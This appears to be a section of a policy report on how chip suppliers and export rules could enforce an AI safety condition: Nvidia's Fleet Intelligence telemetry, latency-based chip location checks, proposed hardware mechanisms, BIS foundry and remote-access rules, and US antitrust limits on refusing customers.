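Nvidia's main source of information after a sale is Fleet Intelligence, software it first presented as a way to spot overheating, wasted power and failing parts. A small program, or agent, runs on each server and sends readings to a service Nvidia hosts. The agent is free, and customers can inspect its code. It can read data from the chips but cannot change how they run.

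Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. Some items describe the machine, such as each GPU's serial number, the driver version and the server's public internet address. Others are repeated readings of power, temperature, memory use, traffic between neighbouring chips, and how much of the time the GPU is using its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Nothing on the list identifies an AI model or records a test result.

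The agent also offers *attestation*, a check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result using a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia's servers compare the result with expected values and return a pass or a fail, once a day or on request. According to Nvidia, the agent supports this check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, though it can still monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

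Nvidia began requiring some customers to use Fleet Intelligence in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November that computing providers in the region had to register with the tool to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for all neoclouds outside the United States, meant to let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing.

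Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time, a small part of what Nvidia has sold. Even if all of them were Blackwell chips, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, they would amount to less than a tenth of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone. The requirement also leaves out the buyers that matter most for a safety condition. Neither American neoclouds nor frontier developers that own data centres in the United States have to run the tool.

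### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

An internet address is easy to disguise, so researchers prefer to locate chips by measuring how long signals take to travel. Nvidia built software that estimates a chip's country partly from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with a key that only it should have, and the server measures how long the answer takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

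*greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it travels at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

A supplier can limit how far away a chip could be by timing its answer to a server in a known location. A dishonest owner can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive early. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method as a way to rule out that a chip is further away than its buyer claims. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. Radio and satellite links are faster, at nearly 300,000 km per second, but even at that speed a 10-millisecond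 answer puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. The chip is probably a good deal closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, both of which make it look further away than it is.

One landmark places the chip somewhere within a circle, and overlapping circles from several landmarks narrow down its location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide and that Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let its chips take part. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

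CSET compared signal timing with four other methods: satellite positioning and similar ways of finding a chip, physical inspections, inspections by post or video, and inventory software. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only signal timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing in any of them.

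Using signal timing to verify a chip's location depends on keeping the chip's key secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but nobody has shown that it works for hundreds of thousands of chips.

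### What the readings leave out

Location matters much more for an export-control condition than for a safety condition. The location of OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, for example, is already known. Even a correct location may not reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

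The other readings are more useful because they could reveal a large training run. A developer running 20,000 H100s at 40 percent of their maximum speed for 60 days would perform about 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, four times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. A supplier that saw this pattern could ask the developer when it planned to admit the evaluator.

Nvidia could not tell from the chips' activity whether an evaluator had tested a developer's model. An evaluator tests a finished model by giving it tasks and examining the answers. Customers use the model in much the same way, so chip activity would look similar in both cases. A site visit wouldn't help either, because Nvidia's staff can count the servers but can't tell what the developer has tested.

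A developer could also leave some of its servers out of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia might notice by comparing the reported serial numbers with its sales records, but it would have no readings from those servers.

### Hardware that could record or limit the work

Proposed chip features would go further. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several that came out of an August 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. They include location checks, records of what a chip has done, limits on how many chips can work together, and licences that expire.

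To produce an *attested workload record*, a meter on the chip would count clock cycles or some other measure of work. A protected part of the chip would sign the count with a private key, and an inspector could use the matching public key to confirm that the count came from that chip. Adding up the counts from a whole cluster would show how much computing power a training run had used.

A more ambitious version could provide the evidence that Fleet Intelligence can't. Like Heim and colleagues, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety evaluation. To satisfy the illustrative clause, the developer would also have to prove that it released the same model it tested, perhaps by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model. The proof would not show that the test was good or that the developer had acted on a bad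 result.

A designer could impose a *cluster limit* by selling chips in fixed groups that communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Or each chip could carry a cap on how many others it may connect to, which the supplier could raise once a developer had met its safety duties. But engineers are getting better at training one model across several clusters, which would weaken both kinds of limit. Fixed groups also need a safe way to replace broken chips.

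An *expiring licence* would enforce a contract term through the chip itself, which would stop working without a valid licence. Bill Foster's version expires after a set time, whereas O'Gara and colleagues describe one that expires after a set number of calculations. A licence for 10²¹ calculations would last an H100 about 29 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed, and much longer if the chip sat mostly idle. Heavy users would therefore have to renew most often, which suits a rule aimed at frontier training. In the paper, a regulator issues the licences, but a chip designer could do it too.

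These ideas are at very different stages. Location checks are nearly ready. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Attested records need confidential computing across thousands of linked chips, but the H100 had the necessary encryption hardware only for single-chip use. Nvidia has since added encryption for the links between Blackwell chips, which removes one obstacle. Proving facts about a training run is still a research problem, partly because many of the chips in a large run never handle the input data directly. Expiring licences could use existing security features, but making the licences hard to remove would probably require new chips, which designers plan years in advance.

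*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Existing hardware would be enough for some, while others would need major investment. But states can send inspectors and pass laws, whereas a chip company has only the powers its customers agree to.

More capable mechanisms also have greater drawbacks. Nvidia could use readings of power and chip activity to see how busy each developer's clusters were, which would be commercially valuable because it owns shares in several of those developers. Detailed workload records could expose trade secrets if the protection failed, and a government could use them for surveillance. All of Nvidia's objections to kill switches also apply to expiring licences. O'Gara and colleagues also expect well-funded attackers, possibly including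 states, to try to defeat any mechanism that matters.

An evaluator's signed statement avoids most of these problems. It needs no new hardware, and the supplier learns only whether the evaluation took place. Until suppliers have tried such statements, it would be hard to justify using cryptographic proofs for the clause's duties.

### Two earlier limits on how buyers used Nvidia's cards

Nvidia has twice restricted what buyers could do with its products after the sale, both times for commercial reasons. In late 2017 it changed the driver licence for its GeForce and Titan graphics cards to prohibit their use in data centres, except for blockchain work. Nvidia said that it had not designed the cards for round-the-clock use in large installations. The rule also protected sales of its data-centre cards, which cost thousands of dollars, while a GeForce card cost hundreds and was good enough for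 many AI tasks.

The restriction was in the driver licence because Nvidia sells the card but only licenses the software. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (May 2017), the US Supreme Court held that a company gives up its patent rights in a product when it sells it, whatever restrictions it attaches. The seller can still sue its own customer for breach of contract, but it can't use a patent against someone who later buys the product second-hand. A safety condition on chips would likewise bind only the first buyer unless each buyer had to pass it on.

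The licence had some effect, and a Japanese hosting company withdrew servers that used the cards. But O'Gara and colleagues report that other customers bought gaming cards in large numbers and linked them together to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Nvidia had no good way to see what happened inside private data centres, and it had little to gain from suing small customers.

In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed, because cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. It soon applied the limit to other new cards. At the same time it offered miners a separate line of processors, which brought in about $550 million in the following fiscal year. The limit served Nvidia's interests by keeping gamers supplied and steering miners to another product.

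Users later defeated the limit, and in September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining. Nvidia was trying to detect one well-known type of calculation on its own hardware, and it had a strong financial reason to succeed. A safety limit would be much harder to build, because careful and careless developers perform the same kinds of calculation.

These cases do show that Nvidia will police how its products are used when it profits from doing so. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chip companies might adopt monitoring hardware for the same reason, to keep each product in its intended market. A supplier could use the same hardware to enforce a safety condition, but it would have less reason to maintain the hardware for that purpose.

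### What a supplier can still withhold

Once the chips are running, a supplier's remaining power comes from what the buyer will want next. The table ranks four levers by how much they could hurt a frontier developer.

| Lever | How soon it bites | How hard it bites |
|---|---|---|
| Future chip supply | At the next delivery, in weeks or as much as a year | Very hard during a shortage |
| Software updates | Over months, as old versions fall behind | Moderately |
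| Engineering support | Within days | Lightly for the best-funded developers, harder for others |
| Warranty | Over months and years, as chips fail | Lightly |

Customers already treat future supply as a reason to accept monitoring. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new export rules could slow business with honest customers. But if promising to use Fleet Intelligence would help those customers get approved for GPUs, he said, "then, by all means, we're going to do it."

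*Software updates* matter because they often make existing chips faster and support new kinds of model. A developer that stopped receiving them could keep using the version it had, so it would fall behind only gradually. A supplier that withheld updates for safety reasons would have to keep providing security fixes, since withholding those could make a powerful model easier to steal.

Of the things a chip supplier provides after the sale, *engineering support* is the quickest to withdraw. Nvidia could take its engineers off a customer's project tomorrow, which would immediately hurt a start-up in the middle of a difficult training run but would only inconvenience OpenAI or Anthropic.

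Refusing *warranty* service is slower because it has no effect until chips break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. If each had required a new chip, Meta would have replaced about 8 percent of its chips a year at that rate. A developer could manage for some time by buying spares or paying someone else for repairs. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips that Nvidia could not legally sell or service there.

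A supplier could combine these measures. It could first withdraw engineering support, which it can restore just as quickly, and delay the next delivery only if the developer still refused to admit an evaluator. None of these measures would stop a release planned for next week. To do that, the supplier would need a compute provider's help.

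## What the law already makes foundries and chip sellers check

Nvidia deals directly with some of the developers that use its chips, but TSMC usually knows only the designer that placed the order. Knowing only the designer was not enough in October 2024, when a chip TSMC had made for a Chinese designer turned up in a product from Huawei, which TSMC could not legally supply without a US licence. Three months later BIS ordered foundries to check their customers much more thoroughly, and in November 2026 it tightened those checks again. These checks enforce export controls, but they also show in detail what a government can require a chip supplier to find out.

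### The Sophgo order

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found an Ascend 910B processor on a Huawei card for training AI models. According to Asia Times, TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen affiliated with the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain, and reported the case to the Commerce Department. Sophgo and Bitmain denied any business relationship with Huawei. A Chinese news site reported that TSMC had destroyed all the wafers involved, presumably those it had not yet delivered.

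In April 2025 Reuters reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, who had helped propose customer checks for compute providers, that TSMC had made almost three million chips matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. If each chip had about a third of an H100's computing power, together they equalled roughly a million H100s, more than seven times what Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

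Reuters also reported that TSMC, which called itself a "law-abiding company", could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. The Commerce Department had announced no penalty by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it still intends to. Evertiq, a trade publication, compared TSMC's case with that of GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that had recently paid $500,000 for sending 74 unlicensed shipments, worth $17.1 million, to an affiliate of SMIC. That fine was about 3 percent of the goods' value. At the same rate, TSMC would pay about $15 million on sales of $500 million, so a foundry deciding how closely to examine its customers has little idea what a mistake would cost.

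In November 2024, the US Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping AI processors made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, according to Reuters' *US orders Taiwan Semiconductor to stop advanced chip shipments to China* (2024). The department added Sophgo to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, in January 2025.

TSMC already had duties before this. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whatever the customer claimed about its performance. In explaining its January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) listed the weaknesses of this warning. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were still powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a chip just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. The foundry's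 contract might forbid it to examine the design file, and even if it could, performance was hard to judge from the file.

BIS concluded that a foundry should rely on facts it could verify without trusting the customer, such as the manufacturing process and transistor count.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

An American agency can give orders to a Taiwanese foundry because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software, and the US claims legal authority over what those factories produce. The January 2025 rule covers logic chips made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip meant for a data centre, and must follow the licensing rules for restricted chips unless it can rebut that presumption.

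There are three ways to rebut the presumption, and one depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 *approved designers*, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A foundry can accept what these companies tell it about a chip's performance. To join the list, a designer applies to a committee of government agencies. The committee reviews the designer's export compliance record, ownership, relationships with other companies, and ability to prevent the "misuse and diversion of computing resources". Companies based in China or Macau, or with a parent company based there, cannot join.

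The rule also created a temporary category of *authorised designers* for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. An authorised designer must be based in Taiwan or a country the United States considers low-risk, such as Japan or Germany. It cannot have a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also give its foundry the information BIS wants, which the foundry passes on.

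The other two ways depend on who packages the chip. A foundry can rebut the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed places, and certifying that the chip stays below certain limits. If another firm packages the chip, that firm can give the same certification, provided it is one of 24 packaging firms that BIS approved, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. The packager can see whether the finished product contains HBM and how many dies it has, so it doesn't have to rely on the designer for that information.

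The limits apply to the finished package and rise over time for chips without HBM.

| Finished chip | Limit in 2025 and 2026 | Limit in 2027 | Limit from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With HBM | 30 billion transistors | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| Without HBM | 30 billion transistors | 35 billion | 40 billion |

BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028, but the 35-billion-transistor limit presumably still applies that year. The H100, a leading AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, more than twice that limit.

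The foundry doesn't count transistors one by one or ask the designer for a number. It calculates an approximate count for each die:

*approximate transistor count = most transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × area of the die in square millimetres*

On a process that fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 330 square millimetres counts as having 33 billion transistors, even if the designer left part of it empty. The foundry then adds up the counts for all the dies in the package, so splitting a 40-billion-transistor design into two dies of 20 billion does not lower the total.

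If this rule had been in force earlier, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, because it is Chinese. For its order to go ahead, either TSMC or a vetted packaging firm would have had to certify the finished chip's transistor count, regardless of Sophgo's assurances about the final customer. Sophgo could still have ordered a weaker chip, but probably not one that Huawei would have wanted for training large models.

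### Vetting forms and quarterly reports

The foundry must complete a know-your-customer form for each authorised designer. The form covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the transaction appears on a US government screening list, and whether the deal looks odd. A deal might look odd because the order names a freight forwarder as the final destination or because the customer seems to be overpaying. An answer that raises a concern the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag, and the foundry must investigate before it ships.

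The foundry sends these forms to BIS every quarter, along with each designer's name and address, its products and the quantities sold. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few companies can make such chips, while many more design and package them.

From April 2026, a designer was supposed to lose its temporary authorised status unless it applied for full approval, and it would then keep that status for only 180 days after applying. A few days before the deadline, BIS moved it to 31 December 2026 in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), partly to give itself more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day will count as authorised until the end of June 2027.

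By then it was uncertain what the foundry rule still required. BIS had written it in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule, and it relied on the worldwide licence requirement that the Diffusion Rule created. The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but took 18 months to remove its text from the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that it was unclear which related provisions remained valid. As late as August 2026, it was disputed whether foundries still had to carry out their duties. BIS's extension of the deadline suggested it thought they did, and in November it settled the question by making the duties stricter.

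### Taiwan's own list

Taiwan has its own export controls. In June 2025 its government added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies now need government permission to supply either of them. This gives TSMC a second legal reason to refuse Huawei that would remain if the United States relaxed its rules.

But checking names against a list would not have stopped the Sophgo order, because it was placed in Sophgo's name. The American rule can catch such an order because it also depends on which chip is being made.

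### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

BIS published its new rule during the Megaspeed scandal, three days before the rule took effect. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. This is unusual for an export rule and suggests that the White House wanted direct control over the response. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and makes three changes that matter for foundries and chip sellers.

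The Korean newspaper ETNews explains that a foundry or packaging firm can no longer clear a chip by certifying its transistor count if the designer, or its ultimate parent, is based in China, Russia or another country that already faced restrictions on AI chips. The same now applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All these designers' chips can now escape the presumption only through the designer's own status. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia, designing chips just under the limit, and having them made in Taiwan or South Korea.

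BIS also now requires a licence to ship AI chips to those five countries, because it considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

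The third change concerns remote access. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls therefore did not stop a foreign data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

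The duty continues after the sale. A data centre that first serves Japanese customers and later rents a large amount of computing power to a Chinese one needs a licence for the change, even if it bought its chips second-hand. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and those that don't will face future export restrictions.

Under export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. In practice, Nvidia has to ask a neocloud who its tenants are, because not asking would not free it from the duty. BIS also expects sellers, foundries and data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership.

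### How much computing power is "significant"?

BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

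Around 300 of the newer Blackwell chips would reach the threshold, filling a little more than four of Nvidia's 72-processor racks.

This cluster is small by the standards of a frontier developer, but it could train a capable model. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, which equals about five months on 760 H800s. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

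The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several *linked* ones, which share work and data over a network as if they were one facility. Suppose a neocloud has three sites in different countries and rents Chinese companies the equivalent of 300 H100s at each. The neocloud needs a licence if the sites are linked, because they total 14.2 million TPP, but not if they are separate, because each provides only 4.7 million. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

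### One order under both rules

As an example of the effect on foundries, suppose a chip designer not approved by BIS orders a chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM. TSMC packages it in Taiwan and ships it to the designer's home country in March 2027.

| Where the designer is based | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Passes | Passes |
| Germany, with a German parent | Passes | Passes |
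| Germany, with a Chinese parent | Passes | Needs a licence |
| Singapore | Passes | Needs a licence, unless BIS approves the designer first |
| United Arab Emirates | Passes | Needs a licence, unless BIS approves the designer first |
| China | Passes, though other controls could still block it | Needs a licence |

Under the January 2025 rule, the designer's home country does not affect this order. Once TSMC certifies that the chip has no HBM and is below the 2027 limit of 35 billion transistors, the presumption no longer applies. The Entity List might still block the Chinese designer's order, as might the letter TSMC received in November 2024 if the chip is an AI processor.

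Under the current rule, TSMC can use the count only for the Taiwanese designer and the German one with a German parent, even though the chip and the count are the same for all the designers. For the others, TSMC has to establish who owns the company before it can consider the chip. A designer with a Chinese parent can't obtain approval, even if it moves its office from Shanghai to Munich.

If TSMC shipped the chip in December 2026 instead, the limit would be 30 billion transistors and no one could use the packaging route. Adding HBM to the chip would have the same effect in any year. A Taiwanese start-up with a 60-billion-transistor AI chip could never use that route, so its access to TSMC on normal terms depends on how quickly BIS deals with its application.

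### TSMC's pause and what the rules cost

TSMC reacted within a day of the rule taking effect. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that the company would halt some Chinese orders on processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtained US licences. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it was aware of the rules and would comply where they applied.

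*TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports by the Financial Times and Nikkei Asia that Samsung had also paused some deliveries, and that TSMC had put several designers from outside China on hold while it reviewed their orders. The pause also affected ordinary products. The 16-nanometre process is about a decade old, and *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes, has about 19 billion transistors, less than a quarter as many as an H100. In October, TSMC could have cleared such a chip by certifying its transistor count, but now it needs a licence.

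ETNews reports concern in South Korea too. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, and small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. The packaging firms invested in becoming trusted to certify chips, but their certificates are now of no use to many customers.

BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce only 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, or less than 190 hours of work for all applicants combined. This estimate covers the time to fill in the form, but not the months a designer may wait for an answer or the sales a foundry loses when a customer gives up and goes to SMIC.

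The industry had asked for clearer guidance, because a foundry that relies on its own judgement can be punished when that judgement is wrong. BIS says it wrote the January 2025 rule in response to public comments asking for this. The rule's fixed limit gave foundries certainty. In November BIS took much of that certainty away for one group of customers, and the foundries responded by stopping chips before reviewing them. This is sensible when fines can reach twice the value of a sale, but it means that a strict rule stops many more chips than regulators were worried about.

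Comments on the new rule are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and how linked data centres are added up to be among the main issues. The firm also says that BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese tenants were legal. If BIS is right, some data-centre operators may have broken the law while relying on what they took to be BIS's advice.

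### What the checks still miss

A Chinese developer could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of three unrelated companies without any of them reaching the threshold. The developer would have trouble training one large model across all three, but it could run separate experiments or serve customers.

The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts and products people see online, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. But a company such as ByteDance develops both recommender systems and large language models, and a data centre would have to know which its chips were running. That is hard to tell without looking at the customer's code.

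Ownership checks also have a gap. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary does not automatically face the same restrictions. The AI chip rules separately cover many of these subsidiaries based on where their ultimate parent is located, but that test can miss an investor who controls a chip designer through a minority stake or shares held in a friend's name.

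### Could the same checks carry a safety condition?

A foundry or chip seller now checks who its customer is, who owns the customer, how powerful the chips are and where they will go. A safety condition would require it to check how a developer tests and secures its models. A government could adapt the existing procedures fairly easily, and the table outlines how it might do so.

| Export rule today | A safety version |
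|---|---|
| Presume that an advanced chip is for a restricted data centre | Presume that a buyer of more than 10,000 AI chips will train frontier models |
| Approve designers with a good compliance record | Approve developers whose safety practices an agency has reviewed |
| Accept a certificate from an approved packaging firm | Accept a certificate from an approved evaluator |
| Report authorised designers' orders every quarter | Report large buyers' orders and evaluations every quarter |
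| Count transistors and look for HBM | No equivalent |

The missing entry in the last row is the hardest to supply. BIS based its rule on transistor counts because it had found that customers could misrepresent a chip's performance. A packaging firm has the whole chip, so the count does not depend on the designer's honesty. An evaluator has no measurement comparable to die area for determining whether a model is safe. A seller could check an evaluator's certificate as easily as it now checks a packaging firm's name against a list, but the government would first have to decide which tests count and which evaluators to trust.

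The foundry is also poorly placed to make this check because it rarely deals with the developer, except when the developer designs its own chips. Alphabet and Meta are on the list of approved designers and also train frontier models. The committee that can remove them from the list already considers how well a company guards against the misuse of computing resources. BIS could interpret that criterion to include protecting powerful models from theft, but it has not done so, and the wording was probably meant for diversion and military use. That interpretation would not cover OpenAI's own chip if Broadcom, which is also approved, counts as the chip's designer.

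The remote-access requirement is a better starting point because it already takes account of who uses the computing power. It applies to changes of use after the sale, and it places a duty on the data centre, which can cut off a tenant. To turn it into a safety condition, BIS would have to ask what the tenant does with the computing power as well as where its parent company is based. For example, a licence for a data centre in Malaysia could require any tenant using more than a set amount of computing power to admit an evaluator before releasing a model.

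BIS has tried before to attach conditions on how customers behave to chip exports. The AI Diffusion Rule set security standards for large foreign data centres, which covered cybersecurity, the supply chain and staff, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The rule that introduced the remote-access requirement repealed these standards, so the current administration is extending checks on customers' identity while dropping one of the few checks on their conduct.

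BIS needed eight extra months to work through applications from the many chip designers. Capacity would be less of a problem with frontier developers, because there are perhaps a dozen of them and an agency could review each in far more depth. But BIS employs specialists in trade and semiconductors, so it would need people who can judge a safety evaluation, or another agency to do the judging.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports to protect national security and foreign policy. BIS could probably justify a safety condition on a foreign data centre by citing weapons of mass destruction, which the act mentions and which BIS already gives as a reason for controlling AI chips. But the act gives BIS no such power over a sale from Nvidia to a developer in Ohio, so Congress would have to pass a law to impose a safety condition on domestic sales.

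## Whether competition law would allow safety conditions

Without such a law, a chip supplier would have to impose the condition itself, and a developer that lost its place in the queue for chips might sue under competition (antitrust) law. The risk depends largely on whether the supplier acts alone. US courts give a single company wide freedom to choose its customers, even when it dominates its market, but they are hostile to competitors who agree to turn a customer away. European law places more limits on a dominant company acting alone. In China, Nvidia has promised the competition regulator that it will keep supplying customers on equal terms.

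A supplier that lost an American case would have to pay three times the plaintiff's losses, plus legal fees. If a missed delivery cost a developer $1 billion, a 5 percent chance of losing the lawsuit would add $150 million to the supplier's expected cost. That is small compared with the sales a safety clause might put at risk, but the supplier would also face years of litigation and have to hand over internal emails.

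### The freedom to choose customers

The main American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfairly excluding rivals, even if it acts alone.

Colgate, a soap maker, told shops what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) that a manufacturer may announce its terms in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who does not follow them, provided it does not intend to create or maintain a monopoly. On the same principle, a chip designer could announce that it will supply chips last to developers who do not admit an outside evaluator.

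The buyer signs the illustrative sales clause, which turns the supplier's policy into an agreement, so Section 1 applies. But since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), courts have judged most non-price terms between a supplier and its buyer under the *rule of reason*, which weighs a term's harm to competition against its benefits. A duty to admit an evaluator adds to a developer's costs, but it does not obviously weaken competition between chip designers or between developers who all have the same duty.

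The supplier could avoid Section 1 by publishing the rule as its own policy and not asking buyers to sign it. It would lose little, since the clause's only penalty is a later delivery, which the supplier can impose by itself unless a buyer's contract already guarantees delivery dates. In that case, the supplier would need the buyer's agreement to any delay.

### When a monopolist has to sell

*Aspen Skiing* (1985) is the main case in which the Supreme Court held a monopolist liable for refusing to deal. One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. The larger company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent in four years. The Court thought the larger company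 had given up sales to hurt a smaller rival.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability under Section 2. It refused to use antitrust law to make Verizon share its telephone network with rivals on better terms. The justices worried that judges would become central planners, setting prices and quantities for an industry they did not understand.

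Both cases concerned rivals, while most developers are only customers of a chip designer. A monopolist can still break the law by refusing to serve a customer if the refusal is aimed at a rival. In *Lorain Journal* (1951), the dominant newspaper in an Ohio town refused to print advertisements for businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station, and the Court ruled against the newspaper. Nvidia would be in the same position if it delayed deliveries to developers who bought AMD chips and called the delay a safety measure.

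Google and Amazon are harder cases, because they buy Nvidia's chips for their cloud businesses and also design competing ones. If Nvidia moved Google to the back of the queue, it would be disrupting a long and profitable relationship with a rival, much like the one at Aspen. Nvidia would argue that it had a reason unrelated to competition. A court would look for evidence of this in how Nvidia had treated other buyers that broke the same rule.

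### Why Qualcomm won

The closest precedent involves Qualcomm's "no license, no chips" policy. Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that every phone maker needs. It would sell chips only to phone makers that had also licensed its patents, and they paid royalties on every phone, even one with a rival's chip inside.

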